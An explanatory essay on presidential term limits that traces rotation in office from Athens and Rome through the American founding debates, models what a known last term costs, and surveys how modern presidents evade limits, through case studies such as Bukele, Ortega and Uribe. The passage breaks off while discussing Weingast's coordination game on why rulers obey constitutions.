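Voters can control a ruler through elections only while he can still lose one. A ruler who stays for decades has time to choose the judges, generals and election officials, make people dependent on his favours, and make others afraid to oppose him. Rotation in office is the rule or practice that officeholders must give way to others after a fixed time, so that a ruler leaves before he becomes too powerful to remove. It applies to good rulers as well as bad ones, so nobody has to prove an abuse first.

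Sitting presidents are hard to beat, according to figures collected in *Constitutional End Games* (legal scholars Rosalind Dixon and David Landau, 2020). In African elections between 1992 and 2006, incumbents won 93 per cent of the time, while candidates who hoped to succeed an outgoing president of their own party won 52 per cent. The gap was narrower in the more competitive African democracies, at 64 per cent against 50. Popularity may explain part of the gap, since a president who expects to lose can decide not to run. But parties seem to lose much of their advantage when they must change candidates. Kenya's ruling party lost the presidency in 2002, when Daniel arap Moi stepped down after 24 years.

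### Athens and Rome

In classical Athens, citizens filled most public offices by lot for one year. A man could hold each civilian office only once, except that he could sit twice on the Council of 500, which prepared the assembly's business. Because an official who could not hold the post again had no re-election to lose, the Athenians used the threat of a trial to restrain him. At the end of the year he submitted his accounts to auditors, and any citizen could bring a complaint against him. He could not leave the country or dispose of his property until he had passed the audit.

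The Athenians made an exception to rotation for generals, whom they elected and could re-elect without limit, presumably because they valued experience in war. Pericles won the post 15 years in a row, but his long service did not protect him from the assembly, which deposed and fined him in 430 BC.

Rome elected two consuls each year, and each could block the other. A law that tradition dates to 342 BC made a man wait ten years before he held the same office again. The Romans waived such rules when they were frightened. Marius was consul every year from 104 to 100 BC, while Germanic tribes threatened Italy. The Senate could also extend a consul's military command after his year ended. Machiavelli thought these extensions helped to destroy the republic because they gave generals time to win their soldiers' loyalty. After a one-year consulship, Julius Caesar commanded in Gaul for about nine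 years before he led his army into Italy.

In an emergency, a consul could name a dictator, usually at the Senate's request. The dictator had no equal colleague, but he had a defined task and was supposed to resign when he finished it or after six months, whichever came first. According to Roman tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned on the sixteenth day. Six months gave a dictator time to fight a campaign but not to reorganise the state. The Romans appointed dictators regularly until 202 BC and then appointed none for 120 years.

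Sulla revived the dictatorship in 82 BC after winning a civil war. His army controlled Rome, and the assembly passed a law making him dictator, with no time limit, to rewrite the laws and restore the state. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, and took away most of the tribunes' powers. He also restored the ten-year wait between consulships, and then retired. Caesar first became dictator in 49 BC and resigned after eleven days. He later took the office for a year, then for ten years, and early in 44 BC for life. A group of senators killed him that March.

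Both men controlled Rome by force before they took the title, which supports Machiavelli's view that the office itself was not to blame. Earlier dictators probably kept to the time limit because they would soon need the other senators' goodwill again and had no army that would follow them against the Senate.

### The American argument over rotation

The first constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, required rotation in office. A delegate could serve in Congress for no more than three years in any six, and nobody could preside over it for more than one year in any three. Several states also limited how long their governors could serve. Virginia's governor could serve three one-year terms in a row and then had to wait four years before serving again.

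The convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787 at first favoured a single seven-year term for the president, but settled on four-year terms with no limit on re-election. Anti-Federalists, who opposed the constitution, thought this was a serious mistake. George Mason told Virginia's ratifying convention in June 1788 that a president who could be re-elected always would be, and that the result would be an "elective Monarchy". He expected France and Britain to intervene to keep a friendly president in office, and argued that they would have no reason to do so if the president could not legally continue. He was willing to accept a limit of eight years in office in any twelve or sixteen.

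In *Federal Farmer, no. 14*, the pseudonymous Federal Farmer expected that nine in ten presidents who could keep the office for life would make keeping it their main aim, filling posts with their supporters and perhaps preparing a favourite son to succeed them. A president who has to leave on a fixed date gains much less from filling the government with supporters.

Another Anti-Federalist, Brutus, was more concerned about senators. In *Brutus, no. 16*, he argued that they could do favours for powerful friends, who would help them stay in office. He also predicted that people would come to regard losing a seat as a disgrace, and that state legislatures, which then chose senators, would be reluctant to inflict it, so incumbents might stay even without corruption.

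New York's convention debated a proposal to limit senators to six years in any twelve. The *Debate in New York Ratifying Convention* records Robert R. Livingston's objection that rotation was "an absurd species of ostracism" that punished merit and took away the people's right to choose. John Lansing answered that an established politician's influence could "leave to elections little more than the form of freedom". In his view, voters give up one choice so that their later choices still count. Melancton Smith added that every constitution restricts whom voters may choose, for example by setting a minimum age. He also thought rotation would encourage more people to prepare for office by giving them a better chance of getting it.

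Alexander Hamilton defended unlimited re-election in *Federalist 72* (1788). He thought a president barred from re-election would have less reason to do well and would avoid long projects that a successor might ruin. The country would lose his experience just after he had acquired it, and might have to change leaders during a war. Hamilton also thought a new president would want to replace his predecessor's policies and staff.

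Hamilton's most important objection was that term limits would tempt a president to abuse his power in his last months in office. A greedy president who hoped for another term might restrain himself to protect his future income. As Hamilton put it, "His avarice might be a guard upon his avarice." If the same man knew he had to leave, he would take what he could. An ambitious president might try to seize power, and if he was popular, the voters might help him because they resented a rule that stopped them from re-electing him. Those who did leave would wander about "like discontented ghosts", longing for a post they could never hold again.

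The Federal Farmer had already answered the point about plunder, but weakly. He wanted a minimum age of 40 or 45, so that a rich president would retire to his estate and a poorer one would find another respectable office. He also noted that the president need not handle public money himself. He overlooked contracts, pardons and appointments, which a president can sell without touching the treasury.

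Hamilton and the Federal Farmer could both be right, because they feared different abuses. A president who must leave office for good has more reason to steal, while one who can stay has more reason to take control of the institutions that could remove him. A drafter who thinks courts and voters can recover from theft more easily than from entrenchment should prefer rotation, provided the president actually leaves.

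### From custom to the Twenty-Second Amendment

George Washington left the presidency after two terms in 1797, and later generations treated his departure as a precedent. But he had not believed in compulsory rotation. In April 1788 he wrote to the Marquis de Lafayette that he differed widely from Lafayette and Thomas Jefferson on the subject. He thought no president could keep himself in office by intrigue except "in the last stage of corrupted morals and political depravity". He also saw no sense in giving up the services of a man whom everybody wanted in an emergency.

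Annenberg Classroom's *Twenty-second Amendment Timeline* says that Washington left office partly to prevent king-like rule, but the Heritage Foundation emphasises his dislike of growing partisanship and his wish to retire. The second explanation fits his letter better, although he may have changed his mind in office. Jefferson strengthened the custom by also stepping down after two terms, in 1809. In 1880 Ulysses Grant sought a third term but failed to win the Republican nomination.

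According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Terms and Tenure*, presidents served no more than two terms for over 140 years, until Franklin Roosevelt won a third in 1940 and a fourth in 1944. Europe was at war in 1940, and voters chose to keep a president beyond two terms, as Washington had wanted them to be free to do. Congress proposed the Twenty-Second Amendment in 1947, and the states ratified it in 1951.

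The Twenty-Second Amendment forbids anyone to be elected president more than twice (Justia, *Twenty-Second Amendment of the US Constitution*). A person who has served more than two years of another president's term may be elected only once. A vice president who takes over with two years left can therefore serve ten years in all.

A numerical limit is easy for the public to understand. Voters may disagree about whether a president has abused an emergency power, but they can easily tell whether a president has exceeded a two-term limit. Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, argue that this clarity probably makes term limits easier to enforce.

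President Trump has tested Americans' commitment to the two-term limit. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump says he has the right to run for a third term* (2026) relays a CNN report that he told a crowd in Iowa in October that he believed he could run again, while acknowledging that the law doesn't allow it. Shortly before the November midterms, he accepted that the Twenty-second Amendment prevents him, according to the Free Press Journal's *'I'd Love To Run Again If I Had Chance'*. Such talk can affect other candidates even if he never runs. Roll Call's *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked* (2026) quotes a professor who says that Roosevelt's hedging in 1940 kept other Democrats "frozen".

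### What a known last term costs

The simple model of a bargain between voters and a ruler quantifies Hamilton's objection to term limits. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.9 settles for rents of 0.1 a term if he can always run again, but takes the maximum of 1 in a term he knows is his last.

With a two-term limit, the ruler will still accept 0.1 in his first term, because 0.1 now plus 1 in his last term, worth 0.9 × 1 today, equals the 1 he could seize immediately. His average over the two terms is (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55, compared with 0.1 without a limit. The average would be 0.4 with a three-term limit and 1 with a single-term limit.

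The figure of 0.55 assumes that voters can commit to re-electing a ruler who behaves well in his first term. They have a reason to break that commitment, because he will take 1 in his second term, while a newcomer would take only 0.1 in his first. But if rulers expect voters to replace them after one term, they will all take 1 in their first term, and the average rises to 1. A political party could help by restraining a president who cannot run again, since the party still needs votes.

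Real politicians respond less sharply than those in the model. In "Electoral Accountability and Corruption" (2011), the economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used federal audits to compare Brazilian mayors who could run again with mayors in their last permitted term. Those who could run again misappropriated 27 per cent less, compared with 90 per cent less in the model. Many last-term mayors presumably cared about their reputations, their parties, another office or staying out of prison.

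The model also leaves out the main reason for term limits, because it assumes that voters can dismiss a ruler as easily in his tenth term as in his first. Suppose that a long-serving ruler has packed the courts and the election commission, so that he would lose office only 9 per cent of the time if he took everything. Voters would then have to tolerate rents of about 0.55 a term, the same as the average under a two-term limit. If he were any more secure, rents would be lower under the limit, and this comparison does not count repression or other harms that are not rents.

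African incumbents lost 7 per cent of their elections in the figures above, which looks close to this threshold, but that rate covers every incumbent who ran, and those who took everything may have lost more often. The comparison suggests only that incumbents in some countries could plausibly be entrenched enough.

### Choosing a term limit

Dixon and Landau classified the rules as of 2019 in countries with presidential or semi-presidential systems. A semi-presidential system has both a president and a prime minister who answers to parliament.

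| Rule | Share of countries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One term for life | 8% | Mexico |
| One term, then a break | 8% | Panama |
| Two terms, then a break | 7% | Brazil |
| Two terms for life | 57% | United States |
| Two terms, unclear whether a return is possible | 4% | |
| No limit | 16% | Cameroon |

A single long term gives a president time to finish projects and no reason to use the government for his own re-election. Mexican presidents serve six years and can never hold the office again. One party governed for most of the twentieth century while this rule was in force, so the rule prevented a personal dictatorship but did not bring the opposition to power. Its weakness is that voters can never reward or punish a president directly, because he cannot run again.

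A lifetime limit of two terms gives voters one chance to judge the president and lets him use what he learned in his first term. But at the end of the second he must leave with no lawful way to return, the situation that worried Hamilton. Dixon and Landau call this an "end game" problem. They argue that a president who can never come back has little to gain by obeying the limit and may try to change the constitution or pressure judges instead.

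One proposal is to ban only consecutive terms. A president who hopes to return has a reputation to protect, so he is more likely to leave on time. While he is away, other politicians can build their own support, and voters can see how someone else governs. In Latin America between 1998 and 2006, sitting presidents who ran for a second consecutive term won 90 per cent of the time, but former presidents who tried to return won only 40 per cent of the time.

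That 40 per cent makes a return less dangerous to democracy, but also less attractive to the president. Suppose he must sit out one term, then has a 40 per cent chance of winning, and could take rents of 1 if he won. If he discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per term, that prospect is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 0.32, to him today. Voters who would take back only a president who had shown restraint could then reduce his rents before the break from 1 to about 0.68. Hamilton expected a temporary ban to be nearly as harmful as a permanent one, because readmission would be "a remote and precarious object". On these numbers he was largely right about the incentive to behave well, though the modest improvement over a permanent ban may still persuade some presidents to leave.

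Dixon and Landau's best example is Ecuador. In 2015, facing street protests, President Rafael Correa accepted that his removal of term limits would not take effect until after the 2017 election. He probably expected to return later. His chosen successor, Lenín Moreno, won that election, quickly turned against him and held a referendum that restored term limits and blocked his return. This shows how much power a president can lose by leaving office, even when an ally takes over. It also gives later presidents in Correa's position a reason to doubt that they could return after stepping down.

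In Panama, Ricardo Martinelli left office in 2014 and could run again after sitting out two terms. He had first tried to amend the constitution, and then to create a new court chamber with judges he chose. His vice president opposed the amendment, and public protests stopped the court plan. The hope of returning may have made it easier for him to leave, but the resistance seems to have mattered more. Dixon and Landau acknowledge that their examples are not a proper test.

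A president who is allowed to return may also install a placeholder to keep the office for him. Vladimir Putin became prime minister in 2008, when Russia's constitution barred him from a third consecutive term as president. Dmitry Medvedev served as president for four years and then stood aside for him. The political scientist John Carey argues that any ban should be permanent, because a former president who hopes to come back has a reason to hold down rising politicians in his own party. A permanent ban would not stop a president from ruling through a successor, but it would stop him from taking the office back.

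Dixon and Landau reply that placeholders often develop ambitions of their own, as Moreno did. To make this more likely, they suggest temporarily barring former presidents from other powerful posts, possibly including the leadership of their parties. They also see a case for temporarily barring close relatives from running for president, since relatives are more likely to stay loyal. In Argentina, Néstor Kirchner stepped aside in 2007 so that his wife, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, could run, and many observers thought he kept much of his influence until he died in 2010. But she had already been a successful senator, and a rule against relatives would exclude candidates like her because of whom they married. Dixon and Landau acknowledge that such a rule would probably fall more heavily on women.

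## How presidents get past term limits

A term limit stops a president from entrenching himself only if he leaves office when he reaches it. Term-limit evasion is staying in power beyond the constitutional maximum, usually through legal methods such as an amendment or a court ruling.

### How often presidents try

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), looked for every case between 2000 and August 2018 in which a president's final permitted term was due to end, and found 234 in 106 countries. In 60 of these, somebody tried to get past the limit, and 40 attempts succeeded. A president could be counted more than once. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia faced one limit in 2006 and, after changing it, another in 2010.

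Dixon and Landau report 60 attempts to get past term limits in 234 cases, or about 26 per cent. Versteeg and colleagues put the figure at about one-third because they count only presidents who were still in office when their permitted time ended. The figure rises to about half when they exclude the strongest democracies.

Any formal step, such as an amendment bill or a court case, counted as an attempt. For vaguer proposals, the decision depended on whether the president had done anything concrete and whether unrest had followed. Frederick Chiluba of Zambia qualified because he had spent months bullying opponents into supporting an amendment, although he dropped it the day before it was due to reach parliament. Cristina Fernández de Kirchner of Argentina did not qualify because she never took up her supporters' idea of a third term, although their talk of it brought huge crowds onto the streets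 in 2012. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana did not qualify either. He later admitted that he had wanted to stay but had done nothing about it because he knew he would fail.

If a president like Rawlings privately gives up on staying in office because of a term limit, the limit has worked, but these figures don't include his case. The two-thirds success rate therefore describes presidents who already thought they had a good chance of staying.

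### Amendments, new constitutions, successors and delays

The table sorts the attempts by main strategy. Its percentages are calculated from Versteeg and colleagues' counts and differ from the shares printed in their paper for courts and placeholders.

| Main strategy | Attempts | Share of all attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 67% | 25 |
| Writing a new constitution | 5 | 8% | 5 |
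| Asking courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 10% | 5 |
| Installing a placeholder successor | 6 | 10% | 2 |
| Delaying elections | 3 | 5% | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 100% | 40 |

A president who wants to stay past his term limit is on the firmest legal ground if the constitution is amended to allow it. In Rwanda in 2015, 3.6 million people signed petitions asking parliament to let Paul Kagame run again. Both chambers agreed, and 98.9 per cent of voters approved the change in a referendum. Kagame waited until after the referendum to say he would run again. The new rules could keep him in office until 2034.

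Presidents who tried to abolish term limits succeeded all 16 times, while those who asked for an extra term failed in 11 of 15 attempts. Those who asked for an extra term were probably weaker, since a president with complete control of the legislature has no reason to ask for less than he wants. The difference in success rates therefore doesn't show that larger requests are easier to win.

How the legislature counts votes on constitutional amendments can also matter. *Legalistic autocrats* (2025) compares countries that became democratic since the 1970s by whether their two chambers vote on amendments jointly or separately, and relates this to how well presidents comply with their term limits. In the Philippines, for example, the lower house voted in 2009 for a joint procedure that, according to Ginsburg and colleagues, could have let its 278 members outvote the 23 senators. Many observers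 thought the real aim was to keep President Gloria Arroyo in office, although she denied it and left on time in 2010.

A president who gets a new constitution can argue that his years under the old one do not count toward the term limit. Evo Morales of Bolivia took office in 2006 and oversaw a new constitution in 2009, which allowed two consecutive terms. He had reportedly promised not to run in 2014, but he ran and won after the constitutional court ruled in 2013 that his first term did not count.

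This strategy has a perfect record partly because Versteeg and colleagues count it as a success when a president is legally allowed to run again, even if he loses. In Senegal, the constitutional court let Abdoulaye Wade run again in 2012, but voters defeated him. Writing a new constitution is also risky because a constitutional assembly is harder to control than a legislature. Robert Mugabe's attempt in Zimbabwe produced the country's first presidential term limits.

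Choosing a placeholder successor failed more often than any other strategy. In 2002 Daniel arap Moi of Kenya chose Uhuru Kenyatta, a political novice, as his party's candidate because he thought Kenyatta could "be guided". The senior politicians he had passed over joined the opposition, which won. Choosing a relative reduces the danger of betrayal but may cause a scandal. In 2011 the wife of Guatemala's president divorced him to escape a ban on candidates from the president's family, but the courts barred her anyway. The strategy succeeded twice, when Vladimir Putin used Dmitry Medvedev in Russia and when Heydar Aliyev transferred power to his son in Azerbaijan. Aliyev was gravely ill and died within two months, so he kept power in the family more than for himself.

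A president who wants to delay an election needs a crisis that makes the delay believable, and he usually gains a couple of years at most. José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola gained ten. His term was due to end in 2002, the year the country's civil war ended, but the government kept postponing the vote, saying it needed time to prepare. He faced an election in 2012, under a new constitution that had restarted the count of his terms, and retired in 2017.

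### Why presidents kept to legal forms

None of the presidents in the study simply announced that the limit no longer applied to him, though earlier rulers sometimes did much the same. In 1937, Getúlio Vargas of Brazil voided the constitution that barred him from re-election in 1938 and issued a new one.

Versteeg and colleagues explain the change partly by how modern autocrats come to power. In 46 of the 60 attempts, the leader had first taken office through a democratic election, and such leaders depend on looking legitimate. The researchers also point to the clarity of a numerical limit. The Chinese government violates the constitution's vaguer guarantee of free speech without amending it, but when Xi Jinping wanted more than two terms, the legislature changed the text. The amendment passed in 2018 with 2,958 of 2,964 votes, and Xi began his third term in 2023.

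The finding depends on a broad definition of respecting a constitution. Niger's constitution prohibited amending its presidential term limit. When the constitutional court ruled against President Mamadou Tandja's plans in 2009, he dismissed the court, then took emergency powers without the parliamentary approval the constitution required. Versteeg and colleagues still put him among the presidents who used legal procedures, presumably because he held a referendum. Their evidence shows that presidents want a legal argument for staying in office, but not that the argument has to be sound.

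### Why courts mostly approved, and why Colombia's did not

Courts helped in 30 per cent of the successful evasions. In Nicaragua, Honduras and Bolivia, judges removed term limits that the constitution stated explicitly.

In 2009 Nicaragua's Supreme Court held that constitutional values outrank constitutional rules, so the right to take part in politics on equal terms overrode the term limit on Daniel Ortega. The judges added that the limit would cause his "political death". In 2015 Honduran judges set aside their country's limit, relying mainly on international human rights treaties. Bolivian voters narrowly refused Morales another term in a 2016 referendum, but the constitutional tribunal allowed him one the next year, partly on the grounds that the constitution's drafters had accepted a limit only as a compromise. That reasoning would allow a court to strike out almost any clause that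 came out of political bargaining.

A president needs to persuade only a few judges, and he has often influenced their selection. Bolivians elect the tribunal's members, but two-thirds of the legislature must first approve the candidates, and Morales's party dominated the legislature. Judges may also be afraid to rule against the president. Burundi's constitutional court ruled in 2015 that Pierre Nkurunziza's first term did not count, because parliament rather than the public had elected him. Shortly before the decision, the court's vice-president fled the country, citing death threats.

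Colombia's Constitutional Court is the only national court in the study that stopped an incumbent. In 2005 it accepted an amendment that allowed Uribe a second term, reasoning that the checks on him would survive. When Congress approved a referendum on a third, the court blocked it on 26 February 2010. The judges found procedural defects by seven votes to two. They also held, by five votes to four, that the change would replace the constitution rather than amend it, which only a constitutional assembly could do. Some reports put Uribe's approval at 90 per cent, but he accepted the decision and left office.

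One difference was that Uribe did not control the court. The constitution had timed the appointment of officials so that no president would make too many, and the judges worried about how many a president could make with a third term. Another difference was that the election was three months away, which left little chance of calling an assembly, and an assembly might not have given Uribe what he wanted. But Niger's judges had also ruled against their president, and he replaced them. The Colombian ruling worked because Uribe obeyed it, so it is weak evidence that a court can stop a president who refuses to obey.

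A court outside the country is harder to pack. In 2018 the Caribbean Court of Justice, Guyana's highest court of appeal, overturned a ruling that would have let a former president run again. Versteeg and colleagues hoped that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights would reject the human rights argument too, and in 2021 it did, in an advisory opinion that nobody has a right to indefinite re-election. Bolivia's tribunal followed this opinion in 2023 and reversed its earlier decision. By then Morales was out of office and had quarrelled with the new president, so the judges' position again suited the sitting president.

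### What stopped the attempts that failed

Resistance from the public or other politicians defeated 12 of the 15 failed amendments. Four of the presidents gave up quickly when they saw how little support they had, and eight pressed on.

In Paraguay in 2017, President Horacio Cartes had majorities in both chambers and the help of a former president who also wanted to run again. After the Senate passed an amendment to allow re-election, protesters set fire to its part of the Congress building. The Catholic Church joined the opposition, and Cartes announced that he was backing down in a letter to the archbishop of Asunción. Blaise Compaoré had ruled Burkina Faso for 27 years when protesters burned down parliament in 2014. Several of his allies had already formed their own party, and the army forced him out after the protests.

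In Malawi, President Bakili Muluzi's attempt to abolish the limit failed with less violence. His amendment fell three votes short in July 2002, after eight members of his own party campaigned against it. A second bill, which would have allowed him just one more term, never left committee. By then students, clergy and foreign donors had organised against him, and some businessmen had joined them because they hoped to win more government contracts under a different president.

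In Zambia and Nigeria, the president's own party stopped him from getting past term limits. Ambitious politicians in a ruling party have good reason to want the presidency to become vacant. In Niger, soldiers overthrew Tandja in February 2010. In Honduras, soldiers flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country in 2009 for planning a referendum on changing the constitution.

Versteeg and colleagues conclude that opponents should build broad coalitions rather than trust the courts. A visible amendment gives opponents something to organise around, and surveys in Africa cited by the research institute GIGA show that people value term limits. But the figures cover only what stopped the attempts that failed. To measure how often protest works, one would also have to count the protests that lost. In Cameroon, dozens of people died in riots in 2008, and Paul Biya still removed his limit. Nkurunziza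 stayed in power despite mass protests and an attempted coup.

### The longer record

Ginsburg and colleagues examined 644 heads of state who had served under term limits since 1875. Of these, 45 per cent left early, 44 per cent left when their time was up and 11 per cent, or 71 leaders, overstayed. Among those who did not leave early, 71 of 352, or about 20 per cent, overstayed. In the recent study, a third of presidents tried to stay past their limit and two-thirds of those succeeded, or 22 per cent of the total. The definitions differ, but the two figures give little reason to think that presidents break limits much more often than they used to.

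The two groups of researchers judge this record differently. Ginsburg and colleagues treat a term limit as a default rule that a leader with enough support may override by amending the constitution. They find limits surprisingly effective, especially in established democracies. In their view, a president who wins a fair vote to stay in office has not necessarily abused power. That seems right where opponents can campaign freely, but it is hard to apply to a referendum that 98.9 per cent of voters approve.

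Latin America has the most experience of both presidential term limits and their evasion. Elkins (2021) found in *Term-limit evasions and the non-compliance cycle* that the share of the region's constitutions with such limits has rarely fallen below 85 per cent since 1850. Yet nearly every country has had a president who stayed longer than the constitution allowed when he took office. The exceptions were Mexico, Cuba and the Dominican Republic, but the last is now doubtful because Danilo Medina won a second term in 2016 after an amendment that Versteeg and colleagues count as evasion.

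Elkins describes a cycle in which a president amends or replaces the constitution so that he can stay in office, leaving the country with a newer document that few people feel attached to. Fewer people then defend it against the next ambitious president. Venezuela had gone through more than twenty constitutions by the time Hugo Chávez replaced its constitution in 1999, whereas Mexico's constitution of 1917, which many people admired and other countries copied, has kept its one-term limit.

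Drafters often restore a term limit after its removal, but the restored limit may not count the years a president has already served. Burkina Faso adopted a limit of two seven-year terms in 1991, scrapped it in 1997 and introduced a limit of two five-year terms in 2000. President Compaoré successfully argued that the new limit did not apply to his earlier years in office, which gave him two more terms before the crisis of 2014.

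This pattern fits Elkins's explanation but doesn't prove it, because weak parties and courts could cause both short-lived constitutions and overstaying presidents. He suggests protecting term limits more strongly, in the spirit of "militant democracy", the anti-fascist idea that a democracy may restrict some freedoms to preserve itself. Honduras had already gone far in this direction. Its constitution barred from office anyone who proposed changing the one-term limit, and allowed the state to take away their citizenship. Six years after the army removed Zelaya in the name of that rule, the Supreme Court abolished it.

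### El Salvador

El Salvador's 1983 constitution banned immediate re-election, called alternation in the presidency indispensable and forbade amending that principle. Ordinary amendments needed approval from two successive legislatures. President Nayib Bukele got past these restrictions in four years.

In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele started with the Supreme Court. His party and its allies won more than two-thirds of the seats in the Legislative Assembly in early 2021. On its first day, 1 May, the new Assembly dismissed the five judges of the court's constitutional chamber and chose replacements. On 3 September the new judges ruled that a president could seek a second consecutive term if he left his post six months before that term began. Gedan, in *The Threat to Latin American Term Limits*, groups the ruling with those in Bolivia, Honduras and Nicaragua that used human rights arguments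 against term limits. The Inter-American Court had published its contrary opinion three weeks before the Salvadoran ruling.

Bukele took leave at the end of November 2023, and the Assembly put his private secretary in charge. In February 2024 Bukele won almost 85 per cent of the vote. His popularity came largely from a steep fall in killings after he began mass arrests of suspected gang members in 2022, under emergency powers that also weakened everyone else's rights.

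Bukele still faced a limit after his second term, and amending the constitution was slow. The Assembly changed the amendment procedure first, completing a reform in January 2025 that let a single legislature amend the constitution by a three-quarters vote. On 31 July it used this power to allow indefinite re-election, passing the amendment by 57 votes to 3 on the same day a member of Bukele's party proposed it. The amendment also lengthened terms from five years to six, abolished the run-off round, and moved the end of Bukele's current term from 2029 to 2027. He is now seeking a third term.

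The constitution had required two successive legislatures to approve an amendment, so that voters could elect new members before it took effect. Once the Assembly had removed that requirement, voters had no such chance to react to the end of term limits. Bukele might well have won a referendum, and Ginsburg and colleagues' idea of a default rule would then have been some defence of ending the limits. But no referendum was held, and the judges who first allowed him to seek re-election owed their jobs to his supporters.

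### Togo, Nicaragua and Zimbabwe

Faure Gnassingbé, who became president of Togo in 2005, escaped his term limit by moving power to a different office. A 2019 reform had restored a two-term limit but did not count his earlier terms. In 2024 parliament adopted a new constitution that made the presidency ceremonial and gave its powers to a "president of the council of ministers", whom the majority party chooses and who faces no term limit. Gnassingbé took that post in May 2025. Serzh Sargsyan had tried something similar in Armenia, where he became prime minister in April 2018 after ten years as president, but protests forced him out within a week.

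Nicaragua's president gained further powers after the term limit ended. Ortega's party removed the limit from the constitution in 2014, five years after the court's ruling, and his wife, Rosario Murillo, became vice-president in 2017. Amendments in early 2025 made her "co-president", extended the presidential term from five years to six and gave the couple authority to coordinate the legislature and the courts.

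Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a bill in February 2026 to lengthen terms from five years to seven, which would keep President Emmerson Mnangagwa in office until 2030 instead of 2028 if it applied to him. Under the constitution, however, an amendment that extends the time a person may hold an office cannot benefit anybody who has already held it. Ginsburg and colleagues suggested that such a rule, which Bolivia had in 1880, might work better than punishing people who propose a change, because it removes the incumbent's motive. Supporters of the Zimbabwean bill argued that a longer term does not change the two-term limit. Drafters who use such a clause should make it cover the length of terms as well as their number.

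### The American discussion

Versteeg told UVA Law that evasion of term limits is rare in consolidated democracies and that she thought it unlikely in the United States. The Trump Organization has since sold "Trump 2028" merchandise, and Mulholland's *Constitutional Loopholes* cites this as one reason for the renewed debate about a third term.

The Twenty-Second Amendment bars a two-term president from being "elected" again, but it does not expressly forbid reaching the office in some other way. The legal scholars Bruce Peabody and Scott Gant pointed out in 1999 that a two-term president might run for vice-president and take over when the new president stepped aside. An article in The Bulwark argues that Donald Trump could do this on a ticket headed by JD Vance, much as Putin kept power through Medvedev. The main objection is that the Twelfth Amendment bars anyone "constitutionally ineligible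 to the office of President" from being vice-president. No court has decided whether a person who cannot be elected president is also ineligible for the office.

Trump dismissed the idea in October 2025 as "too cute". It would also depend on a newly elected president giving up the job, and four of the six placeholders in Versteeg and colleagues' study failed their sponsors. A constitutional amendment would be more direct. In January 2025 Andy Ogles, a Republican congressman, proposed one that would allow a third term to a president whose first two were not consecutive. It would need two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states, so 13 states could block it.

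## Why rulers obey a constitution, and when they stop

Álvaro Uribe obeyed the Colombian judges who refused him a third term, while Mamadou Tandja of Niger dismissed the judges who ruled against him. In *Parchment and Politics*, the legal scholar Levinson (2011) quotes a colleague who asked why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels".

Courts alone do not explain why a ruler obeys a constitution, because somebody has to make him obey the courts. If he commands the police and the army, the constitution has to be self-enforcing, meaning that he obeys it because he would lose more by breaking it than by obeying.

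### The people a ruler depends on

Étienne de la Boétie, who later became a French judge, wrote about this dependence in about 1552, while he was still a student. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, he argued that a tyrant stays in power because other people profit from him, not because guards protect him. Roman emperors, he claimed, were killed by their own archers more often than they were saved by their guards. In his account, five or six favourites influence the tyrant and share his plunder. Six hundred people profit under them and give offices to six thousand more, who run the provinces and the finances. In the end, millions have some small stake in the tyranny.

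La Boétie thought the favourites had made a bad bargain. A peasant only has to obey orders, but a favourite also has to guess what the tyrant wants, and may still lose his fortune and his life. Many tyrants died because the people closest to them were afraid of them. La Boétie's remedy was for everyone to stop serving. He was right that a ruler whom nobody serves is only one man, but that is little help to a person who expects to be the only one who stops.

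About two centuries later, Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". A Roman emperor could drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards through their beliefs. They might believe that his government was good for them, that he had a right to rule, or that he would respect their property.

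Hume also saw that fear cannot be the whole explanation, because a tyrant can hurt very few people with his own hands. People fear him mainly because they expect others to carry out his orders. A ruler might therefore survive even if most of his officials had privately turned against him, as long as each believed the rest were loyal.

Opinion also sets different limits in different places. In another essay, Hume wrote that the Turkish sultan could take any subject's life and fortune but could not impose new taxes, while the king of France could tax as he pleased but would be in danger if he attacked individuals' lives and property. Both limits depended on the ruler knowing roughly what his people would not tolerate, rather than on a court.

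### One ruler and two groups

La Boétie's advice fails if people cannot act together. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models this problem as a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler can violate the rights of one group or both, and resistance succeeds only if both groups join it.

The numbers here follow a version used in laboratory experiments in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012). They measure each side's gain or loss compared with what it would have if the ruler left everyone alone. The ruler takes 6 from group A. He keeps 2, gives 1 to group B, and the other 3 are wasted. A group that resists loses 1, whether or not the resistance works.

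| Group A | Group B | Result for A | Result for B | Result for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists | Resists | −1 | −1 | The violation fails |
| Resists | Complies | −7 | +1 | +2 |
| Complies | Resists | −6 | 0 | +2 |
| Complies | Complies | −6 | +1 | +2 |

B gains 1 by complying, whatever A does. If B resisted, it would lose 1 if A also resisted and gain nothing if A complied, so B complies. A can work this out, and resisting alone would increase its loss from 6 to 7, so A complies too. The violation can continue indefinitely, even though it destroys 3 units each time and the two groups could stop it together.

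The ruler could rob both groups and keep 6 instead of 2. But each group would then lose 6 by complying, 7 by resisting alone and only 1 if both resist, so a group should resist if it thinks the other has more than a one in six chance of joining. The ruler is much safer if he robs one group and pays the other, which is why so many rulers have a favoured region, tribe, class or party.

In Cason and Mui's experiments, students playing the ruler for money soon learned to take from one of the other two players rather than both. The instructions did not mention rulers or rights. In the first ten rounds, some rulers took from both players, who defeated 69 per cent of these attempts by resisting together. After that, 95.5 per cent of violations were against one player only.

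### What changes if the game continues

B may think differently if the ruler could turn on B next. In Weingast's solution, as Cason and Mui describe it, each group defends the other as long as the other does the same. If either group fails to resist a violation, cooperation ends and the ruler robs both from then on.

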